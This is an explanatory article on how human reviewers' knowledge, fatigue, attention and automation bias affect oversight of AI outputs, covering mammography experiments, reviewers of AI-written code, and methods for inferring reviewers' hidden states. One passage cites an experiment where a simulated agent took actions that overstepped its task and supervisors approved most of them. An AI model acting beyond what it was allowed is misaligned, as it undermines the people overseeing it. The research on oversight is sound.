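# Modelling Human Knowledge, Fatigue, Bias and Attention in Semi-Automated Work

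## How people and machines share a task, and why the person's state matters

In semi-automated work, a machine does part of a task and a person does, checks or can take over the rest. Airline pilots have worked this way with autopilots for decades. Bank staff now do so with software that handles payments, and programmers with AI systems that write code for them to review. How well the person and machine perform together depends on the machine's accuracy and on what the person knows, how tired they are, how they weigh the machine's output against their own judgement, and how much attention they can spare.

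Research on the question is older than modern AI. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, trace the study of vigilance to the Second World War, when Mackworth wanted to know why sonar operators missed faint signs of submarines at the end of their watch. Much of the later work on automation came from aviation. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that findings from cockpits largely carry over to systems that learn from data. In their example, a neural network that runs a heating system leaves people unsure when and why the heater will come on. Older automation caused the same kind of uncertainty, and the network's opacity makes it worse.

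Suppose a radiologist has a hundred mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to read in a day, and an AI system suggests a category for each. The categories come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which radiologists use to grade how suspicious an image looks. She studies the scan, sees the suggestion and enters the category she thinks is right. The system has the image but no data on how she slept, how many years she has done this work, or whether her phone has just rung.

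### Reliance, trust and the errors that follow

Reliance means acting on the machine's output. If the radiologist enters a category because the system suggested it, she has relied on the system, whatever she says about it. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called much the same pair misuse and disuse. They also warned that it is hard to predict whether people will use automation, because trust, workload and risk all affect the decision, these factors interact, and individuals differ widely.

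Trust is the person's belief that the automation will do its job. How much a person trusts a system can differ from how much they rely on it. A radiologist with thirty scans left at the end of the day may accept suggestions from a system she doubts, while a colleague who speaks well of it often overrules it. Wang and Pinto describe experiments on an automated industrial process in which temporary errors reduced trust even though they did no lasting harm to the operation. They also report the view that the real problem is people's failure to understand the conditions under which a tool does well or badly. A radiologist could trust the system about the right amount on average and still rely on it for the kind of scan where it fails.

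Automation bias is giving automated advice too much weight. It produces errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that clearly shows commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced readers, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Over the last 40 scans, these rates give about 62% correct for the inexperienced group and 71% for the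 very experienced, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

These numbers do not transfer directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The experimenters also set the error rate, at 30% of the test scans. A real tool that made fewer errors would mislead its users less often, but it would also give them fewer chances to learn that it makes errors.

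A more recent experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, tested omission errors with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes how ten readers assessed a set of cases unaided, then again six weeks later with the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader catches, fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, the team's abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. Eye-trackers recorded slightly fewer fixations on the cancers that the AI missed when readers used it, 0.44 a second against 0.47. This small change probably explains only part of the large drop in detection. The test set included only 14 such cases, and every reader did the unaided round first.

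The same readers coped well with false alarms. On cases that the AI wrongly flagged, they correctly recognised that there was no cancer more often with the tool than without it (39% against 21%). *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. False marks from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change the ratings of very experienced readers. Experience seems to protect better against a wrong mark than against a missing one, but the protection is incomplete. The most experienced readers in the Dratsch experiment still got more than half of the wrongly labelled scans wrong.

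Complacency is checking an automated system too little because attention goes elsewhere. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. On this account, radiologists who are also taking calls from the wards and dictating reports are most at risk. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review found that automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

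Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that they arise from a changing interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises more recent experiments that fit this idea of change over time. Systems that gave people direct answers led to greater reliance as time went on, and when the answers later turned out wrong, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A common proposal is to make people more aware of automation bias, and an editorial published with the Chen experiment recommends this for radiologists. Greater awareness is unlikely to do harm, but the 2010 review gives little reason to expect that it will be enough.

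### A hidden state that changes over time

Wang and Pinto treat the human operator much as an engineer treats any other component: something with inputs, outputs, internal states that nobody can observe, and ways of failing. Most models of people in semi-automated work share this form. Let $x_t$ be the person's state when case number $t$ arrives, $u_t$ the inputs at that moment and $y_t$ what a computer could record. Then

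$$x_{t+1} \sim P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t \sim P(y_t \mid x_t, u_t).$$

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The left-hand formula describes how the radiologist's state at the next scan depends on her present state and on what has just happened to her, such as a difficult case, a piece of advice or a coffee break. The right-hand formula describes how her state affects her answer, the time she takes and whether she overrides the suggestion. Both formulas involve chance because a tired radiologist is more likely to miss a tumour, but not certain to. The state is a latent variable, a quantity that can only be inferred from the observations.

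Knowledge, in this form, is what she could get out of a scan if she were rested and paying full attention. It grows over months and years, so a model of a single day can usually treat it as constant. Fatigue reduces what she actually gets out of the scan. It builds up over hours and recedes with rest. Attention is the share of her limited capacity that goes to this scan and to checking this suggestion, and it can shift within seconds. Bias is a systematic error in how she weighs her own impression against the machine's advice, and it acts on several time scales. A habit of deferring may last for years, while the pull of one suggestion lasts for one scan. Trust, which alters the weight she gives to advice, can change whenever she notices the system making a mistake.

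Knowledge, fatigue, attention and bias should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. Suppose she misses a tumour. The record shows the same wrong category whatever the cause. If she did not know the pattern, she needs teaching, and if she was tired, she needs a break. If the telephone took her attention, someone else should answer it. If she saw the tumour but deferred to the machine, it might help to hide the suggestion until she has given her own answer.

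Some researchers doubt that states such as workload, trust and complacency belong in a scientific model. Wang and Pinto report the criticism that these are "folk" models, with more common-sense appeal than scientific basis, and the reply that many experiments and computational models support at least workload and trust. They consider the states hard to define and measure but useful for engineering. The criticism is fair when a model adds a variable called fatigue only because accuracy fell. Adding the variable is justified when it also predicts something else, for instance that accuracy will recover after a break.

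### Why one figure for human accuracy is not enough

A simpler approach would be to let either the radiologist or the machine decide, based on which is right more often overall, but this ignores how fatigue affects her accuracy. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when fresh and 75% when tired, the machine is right 82% of the time at any hour, and she reads 50 scans in each state.

| Who decides | Correct, 50 scans while she is fresh | Correct, 50 scans while she is tired | Correct out of 100 |
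|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist throughout | 45 | 37.5 | 82.5 |
| Machine throughout | 41 | 41 | 82 |
| Radiologist, then machine | 45 | 41 | 86 |
| Machine, then radiologist | 41 | 37.5 | 78.5 |

She is more accurate than the machine at some times of day and less accurate at others, so handing over at the right moment gets 3.5 more scans right per hundred than she would alone. A planner who had only the averages would conclude that it hardly matters who decides, because hers is 82.5% and the machine's is 82%. In the last row, the system mistakes her better state for her worse one, and the reverse, and does worse than either she or the machine would alone.

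The size of the gain depends on how her accuracy declines. If it falls steadily from 90% to 75% over the hundred scans, instead of dropping at the halfway point, the handover should come after about 53 scans. The total is then about 84, and the improvement is less than half as large. Real fatigue may follow neither pattern.

The table also assumes that one party decides alone, but the radiologist in the example sees the machine's suggestion before she answers. Her accuracy therefore depends on whether the suggestion is correct, as the Dratsch experiment showed. A realistic model needs at least two accuracies for each state she can be in, one for when the advice is correct and one for when it is wrong.

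### Human review in finance and software

Few organisations appear to plan review with the reviewer's condition in mind. A common safeguard in finance sends a transaction to an employee when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, but doesn't account for the employee's own uncertainty. According to survey data from the market intelligence firm IDC, reported in the Cyprus Mail (2026), 24% of organisations already have AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human intervention, in production in finance. Between 70% and 74% of finance respondents, depending on the task, either review only exceptions or keep a person involved in most decisions.

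IDC warns of two dangers in this arrangement. One is cognitive overload, when the volume of decisions leaves staff tired and slow and they miss warnings. The other is what it calls vigilance atrophy, when people become less alert after a long run of smooth operation and approve without proper scrutiny. The survey figures show how firms organise review but not how many errors reviewers let through, so the warnings rest more on reasoning and older research than on measurement in finance departments. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told American Banker, in *Another potential AI problem* (2026). Hallsworth (2026), in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, points out that the same person can have too much to verify and too little stimulus on the same day, and that the two problems call for almost opposite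 responses. A lighter caseload relieves the overload but may well make the lack of stimulus worse.

In software, people mostly complain of overload. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, but an independent study had a similar result. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) used 24 interviews and 2,590 survey answers at a large software company, and found that AI-assisted authoring had increased the burden on reviewers. Developers who used AI to help with review did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

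The burden is heaviest where strangers can submit work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those who run projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and they now worry more about burnout than about the code. The burden can also ease. The curl project was overwhelmed by poor AI-written security reports in 2025, but by April 2026 it had stopped receiving them and was getting many good ones, most made with AI help.

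Programmers also supervise agents while the agents work, by answering requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed practitioners about these requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, respondents were probably less careful than they said.

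Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure from the coding tool Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of its prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of over-reliance, since most requests may deserve approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which looks more like a change in how they supervise than neglect. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that comes closer to measuring over-reliance, because it could separate the actions that overstepped from the rest. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

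## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a person's state

A longer log of Claude Code's prompts would give a more precise estimate of the 93% approval rate, but it would not show whether users read the requests before approving them. This is an identifiability problem. A hidden quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines whether people's preferences are identifiable in this sense, even from an infinite, exhaustive set of their choices. More data reduces the uncertainty caused by a small sample, but estimating a quantity that is not identifiable requires a different kind of data or an added assumption.

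### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and Maria and Tom each decide which to accept. Maria checks a random half and catches 40% of the errors in it. Tom checks every output and catches 20% of the errors. Neither rejects a correct output. On average, Maria sees five errors and catches two, while Tom sees all ten and also catches two, so each accepts 98 outputs, including 8 wrong ones.

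Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $a$ the share that the reviewer checks, and $d$ the chance that the reviewer detects an error in an output that he or she checks. The share of outputs that the reviewer rejects is then, on average,

$$e \times a \times d,$$

which is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 for Maria and 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for Tom. The match goes beyond the averages. Because Maria picks at random, she has a one-in-five chance of catching any given error, and so does Tom, so no statistical test on their decisions could tell them apart. If Maria instead checked the first fifty outputs and then stopped, all her catches would fall in the first half, and a long enough record would show it. What the record can reveal therefore depends partly on how people spread their attention.

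The difference matters to their employer. Training that raised the detection rate to 80% would let Tom catch eight errors but Maria only four. An instruction to check everything would raise the number of errors Maria catches from two to four but would not change Tom's number.

In practice, the employer often does not know $e$ either. If an AI made only four errors and a reviewer caught half of them, there would also be 98 acceptances. If the employer plants known errors among the outputs, they know how many there were to find. Both reviewers catch a fifth of the planted errors, so $a \times d = 0.2$. But different values of $a$ and $d$ give the same product. For example, a reviewer who checks a fifth of the outputs and catches every error in them would also produce this result. Since neither $a$ nor $d$ can exceed 1, each must be at least 0.2.

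| Kind of data | What it measures | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and rejected outputs | $e \times a \times d$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Planted errors | $a \times d$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Test in which they must examine every case | $d$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Record of where they looked | $a$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same record, for missed errors only | Misses they never looked at | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In an unaided test, reviewers go through a set of cases with no AI output to rely on. This forces $a$ to 1, so their scores estimate $d$, and dividing 0.2 by $d$ gives $a$. The calculation assumes that people detect errors as well at work as they do in the test, but they probably try harder in the test. If extra effort raised Maria's score to 50%, the employer would conclude that she checks 40% of the outputs at work when she actually checks half. The Chen mammography experiment included an unaided round.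 Its readers caught far more of the relevant cancers without the AI than with it, so lack of knowledge cannot explain what they missed with the AI.

A gaze record measures $a$ more directly. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classed an error as a failure of search if the radiologist never looked at the nodule, of recognition if the look lasted less than 600 milliseconds, and of decision if it lasted longer. About 30% of the errors were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of searches for several targets at once, notes that a single cut-off between recognition and decision may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to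 recognise than others. The distinction between looking and not looking is more reliable, and it is the one that separates Maria from Tom. Where reviewers read code or payment records, a log of which files they opened could serve as a cruder substitute.

### Rising approval of AI-written code

Records from real work have the same ambiguity. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. They used a collection of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months of 2025. In this collection, 400 people had each reviewed at least ten pull requests, writing 11,429 reviews in total. Yu and colleagues compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

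People approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews gave comments but no verdict. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Approval of Copilot's code rose by 9.1 percentage points between the halves, while the differences for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance.

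It seems unlikely that reviewers were simply growing more lenient about all code, because that would have raised approval of human-written changes too. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of changes that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of these changes and 30.7% of the agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. These are monthly totals, however, and only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods to follow individually.

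*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second paper on the same 400 reviewers that shares two authors with the first, reports that reviewers wrote fewer comments as approval rose, but that the comments stayed as substantial as before. Yu, Liu and Zhang had expected them to become vaguer and more formulaic. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, with about as many references to specific pieces of code. The rise in approval across tenths, from 27.9% to 42.8%, is based on only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The paper describes approval of human-written code as flat, whereas the first paper reports a decline.

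Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may trust the agents' code because they have learned that it is usually sound. They may be approving changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated, so that after many uneventful approvals they inspect less and approve by reflex.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and this is the evidence for a backlog. Most of that time is probably waiting, so it does not show how long anybody spent reading. Slower reviewers also did not clearly approve more often.

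Yu and colleagues infer habituation mainly from reviewers' comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more tended to cut their comments more (the correlation was −0.56). They argue that reviewers with well-earned trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they attribute the drop in comments to habituation under a growing workload. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong. If the agents' code improved, reviewers who read it as carefully as ever would approve more and comment less, which would produce the same correlation. It may also be sensible to inspect code less closely when its source has proved reliable. Earned trust and habituation can then produce identical behaviour, and differ only in whether the code was reliable enough to justify it.

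Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents received updates during 2025, and they did not measure code quality over time. They found that the typical change was no smaller at the end of the period than at the start, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its quality.

The formula from the two-reviewer example shows how much the missing measure matters. Suppose that at the start 28 of every 100 changes had a flaw and reviewers caught 40% of them, which gives the observed 11.2 requests for changes. At least two explanations fit the later figure of 5.6. If the agents now make 14 flawed changes per hundred and reviewers still catch 40%, then 8.4 flawed changes get through, half as many as the 16.8 at the start. If the agents still make 28 and reviewers now catch only 20%, then 22.4 get through, a third more than at the start. Yu, Liu and Zhang say the cleanest test is the rate of defects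 found after the code was merged, but the data set does not include it. Planting flaws at the start and end of the period would also have shown whether reviewers' catch rate fell, though not whether they were reading fewer lines or reading them less well.

### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

The example of Maria and Tom assumed that both want to catch errors. Without that assumption, their behaviour is even more ambiguous. Tom might catch only 20% of the errors because he thinks most of them are too trivial to send back, in which case there is nothing wrong with his skill or attention.

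Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer people's goals from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour settles here. They write $\pi$ for what a person does in every possible situation, $R$ for a reward function, which gives the value of each action to the person, and $p$ for a planner, which turns goals into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair that satisfies

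$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the goals and always produces $\pi$. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help identify the goals.

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and they find absurd explanations that are close to the simplest possible. For a radiologist, these include that she wants nothing and acts by rote, that her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and that she hates doing exactly that and always picks the worst action available. Each takes barely more code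 than a description of her behaviour alone.

They also show that for any explanation of behaviour, there is another, about equally simple, that reverses both the goals and the planner. A radiologist who wants to find cancers and is good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to miss them and is so bad at missing them that she finds them. In their less contrived poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet, though he is betting as if his hand were stronger. Either she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has concluded from his confidence that she will lose.

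In their case against simplicity, they prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, but only argue informally that the sensible one is more complicated. A critic can answer that the sensible explanation may also be the simplest, since people do seem to produce their behaviour by pursuing goals imperfectly. Physicists face a similar difficulty, because a "law" that lists every event also fits the data, but they have not given up on simplicity. This reply has some force against the absurd explanations but much less against the mirror image, which differs from the sensible explanation by a couple of minus signs. A preference for shorter programs might give one of them a small advantage, but that advantage would never grow with more data, because both predict the same behaviour in every case.

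Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Researchers who call a decision biased are already making such assumptions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can attribute poor performance in an experiment to bias only if the experiment gave participants the information a rational person would need to find the right answer. Of 39 studies that reported biased behaviour, only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition.

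### Assumptions and data that narrow the answer

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested which assumptions are enough to infer a person's goals and biases from behaviour. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not distinguish someone who plans well for a goal from someone who plans as badly as possible for the opposite goal. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational, or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks and can learn their biases from those.

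Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards, some with built-in biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network learned how these people planned. Each method's score was the share of the maximum reward that an agent could earn by acting on the goals the method inferred. Averaged over all the simulated people, a method that assumed perfect rationality scored 67%, and one that assumed rationality with random slips scored 80%. Learning the biases from tasks with known goals scored about 90%, and learning them from a near-rational starting point scored about 86%. Without that starting point, the score fell below 3%, roughly as the theorem would lead one to expect. The neural network did worse than an exact model of planning when the simulated person was perfectly rational, scoring about 87% against 98%. Nobody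 has shown that the same assumptions are enough for real people, who may well have different biases in different tasks.

A person's state is easier to infer at work in one respect, because the employer sets much of the goal. If everyone agrees that wrong outputs should go back, planting errors gives reviewers a task with a known goal. This rules out the explanation that a reviewer wants the opposite and systematically fails to achieve it. It is still unknown how burdensome reviewers find the checking. A reviewer who skips half the outputs may be careless, or may have judged correctly that checking them was not worth the time.

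Observing people in several settings also helps, up to a point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work in which data from several environments reduced the ambiguity about goals, but that work assumed a known form of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann show that more environments need not help when the person's rationality is unknown. Skalse and Abate add that every workable model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, and that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred goals. The same risk applies to models that build in a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to advice.

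Bias can help reveal a person's goals. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a larger reward on one side or the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever side the reward is on, so an observer cannot tell where it is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward, which shows the observer where it is, but only if the observer already knows that the person is an optimist.

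Another option is to settle for a range of answers. *Revealed Information* (2024) gives a method for finding which combinations of goals and prior beliefs about reoffending could explain a judge's bail decisions. Similarly, the planted errors show only that Maria and Tom each check at least a fifth of the outputs. An observer can also look for evidence about the process behind a decision, such as a gaze record. Asking people directly is easier, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

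### Missing, late and outdated evidence

Even a sound model must often be fitted to incomplete data. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that workplace records contain only the decisions people made and their outcomes. If a machine decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a person, the person's record covers only hard cases, and comparing it with the machine's overall accuracy makes the person look worse than they are. The records also do not show what a radiologist would have answered without seeing the machine's suggestion.

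Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of card fraud, which a bank may discover only if it approves the purchase. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 purchases, approves 900 and declines 100, and 9 of the approved ones turn out to be fraudulent. If 90 of the declined purchases were also fraudulent, the analyst caught 90 of 99 frauds, or 91%. If only 10 were, the analyst caught 10 of 19, or 53%, and turned away 90 honest customers. This is a particular problem for learning to defer, which trains a model to decide whether it or a human expert should answer each case, because the training needs correct answers to compare with the human's. The bank could approve a random few of the purchases that the analyst wants to decline and accept some fraud, but a hospital could hardly do the same with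 suspected tumours.

The correct answer may also become known only later. A cancer missed at screening may be found years afterwards, and a flaw in a program may stay hidden until somebody uses an unusual feature. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) describes judging people's decisions as difficult, and sometimes impossible, when nobody can see what the alternative would have led to. Even its method assumes that the consequences of a decision appear immediately.

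A person's state can change while their behaviour is being measured. If Maria's employer plants 100 errors and she catches 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. At 100 outputs a day, with one planted error in every 20, even this rough estimate takes 20 working days. It therefore averages over mornings and afternoons, when she may be working quite differently. Planting errors more often would give a faster answer, but she would then see more errors than usual and might well start checking more carefully.

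## Knowledge, skill and experience

In the example of Maria and Tom, the detection rate $d$ stood for what each reviewer can spot when they look. This single number does not separate general ability, competence on each kind of case, and private information. A radiologist may read scans well in general but be poor at one kind, such as scans of very dense breast tissue. She may also know something about a patient that the machine does not, for instance that the patient felt a lump last week. A hospital can use her general ability and her competence on each kind of scan to decide what training she needs. Whether she has private information matters for deciding if a person should stay involved after the machine has become more accurate than she is.

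### Estimating ability and competence

A reviewer's success rate depends on the cases as well as on the reviewer. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed in the mid-twentieth century to score educational tests, separates the two. In its common two-parameter form, a person with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

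Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger people from weaker ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

Suppose Ana has ability 1, Ben has ability 0, and $a$ is 1 for every case. Ben reviews routine outputs of difficulty 0 and catches 50% of the errors. Ana reviews harder outputs of difficulty 2 and catches 27%. Ana would have caught 73% of the errors in Ben's outputs, and he would have caught 12% of those in hers. A workplace that sends its hardest cases to its best people will produce records like these, in which the better reviewer has the lower catch rate.

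The method needs some overlap between the outputs that different people review. If Ana and Ben never review the same outputs, adding 1 to Ana's ability and to the difficulty of all her cases changes none of the probabilities, so no amount of data would show which of them is better. A set of planted errors that both review would link the two scales.

Giving each person a single $\theta$ also assumes that whoever is better at one kind of case is better at every kind. A model can instead give each person a separate ability for each kind, but this needs far more data. Even 100 planted errors gave only a rough estimate of Maria's overall catch rate. If the employer divided them equally among five kinds and she caught 4 of the 20 in one kind, her rate for that kind could be between about 6% and 44%. Analysts usually assume that a person's abilities are related, and pull estimates based on few cases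 towards that person's overall level. This improves most estimates, but it tends to hide the isolated gaps in knowledge that a trainer would most like to find.

Item response theory usually treats ability as fixed for the length of a test. Bayesian knowledge tracing lets it change. Corbett and Anderson (1995) devised the method for a computer tutor that taught students to program, because they needed to decide when a student had practised a rule enough. It splits a subject into separate skills and assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. If $L$ is the current probability that the student knows it, $S$ the chance of slipping despite knowing it, and $G$ the chance of guessing right without knowing it, then

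$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G}, \qquad P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{LS}{LS+(1-L)(1-G)}.$$

The practice itself may also have taught the student something. If $T$ is the chance of learning the skill at each attempt, the estimate for the next attempt is

$$L_{\text{next}} = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \big(1-P(L \mid \text{answer})\big)T.$$

If a code reviewer has an estimated 40% chance of knowing how to spot a certain security flaw, with $S = 0.1$, $G = 0.2$ and $T = 0.1$, spotting one raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the allowance for learning brings it to 0.775. Missing one lowers the estimate to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, and the allowance for learning then raises it to 0.17. Corbett and Anderson's tutor moved a student on once the estimate reached 0.95.

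The method needs little computation and is easy to explain, which largely explains why teaching software has used it for so long. It transfers less well to a workplace. A slip covers everything that stops a knowledgeable person from answering correctly, including fatigue and a ringing telephone. Quite different values of $L$, $S$, $G$ and $T$ can also fit the same sequence of answers almost equally well, which is the identifiability problem again. In its original form, the model also assumes that people never lose a skill.

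### What the person knows that the machine does not

A person can be less accurate than a machine and still add useful information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two features, one of which only the expert can see. The expert uses both features crudely, while an algorithm uses its one feature precisely. The algorithm can be much more accurate, but the expert's predictions still contain information that the algorithm could not learn from its own data, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

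Their test asks a narrower question. Let $X$ be the inputs available to the machine, $\hat{Y}$ the expert's judgement and $Y$ the outcome. If the expert adds nothing to the inputs, then

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

meaning that among cases with the same inputs, the expert's judgement has no statistical connection with the outcome. To check this, the analyst pairs cases whose inputs are identical, or as near as possible. Within each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the two judgements. The analyst counts the expert's errors, repeats the tossing many times, and counts how often the shuffled judgements do at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert was telling apart cases that look the same in the data. The method needs no theory of how the expert thinks, and so avoids most of the difficulties of inferring a person's goals or biases.

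Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease, to judge who can safely go home. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all patients needed admission, meaning that they required urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of going home. Physicians made the right decision for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and would have caught 98% of those who needed care, while physicians caught 99%.

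On accuracy alone, there is a case for letting the score decide, but the test suggests that the physicians had information beyond the nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of these, the physicians had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. If they had no additional information, each of the 44 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

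The 44 pairs show that the physicians knew something, but not how useful that knowledge was. Nor do they rule out giving a machine the same information. The score omits whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, which a physician can ask about and a hospital could add to its forms. A more serious objection is that the decision may affect the outcome. Patients can receive urgent hospital treatment only after admission, which could create part of the link between decision and outcome. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and that the data include patients who went home and returned. These points reduce the problem but do not remove it, and they list effects of decisions on outcomes among the limits of the method.

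Exact matches are rare when the inputs are images or long records. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace pairs with larger groups. They look for groups of cases within which no algorithm from a chosen class can predict the outcome to any useful degree, and then check whether the expert's judgement can. Within such a group $k$, they prove that

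$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y-\gamma_k-\beta_k\hat{Y})^2\big] + 4\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y,\hat{Y})^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] + 2\alpha.$$

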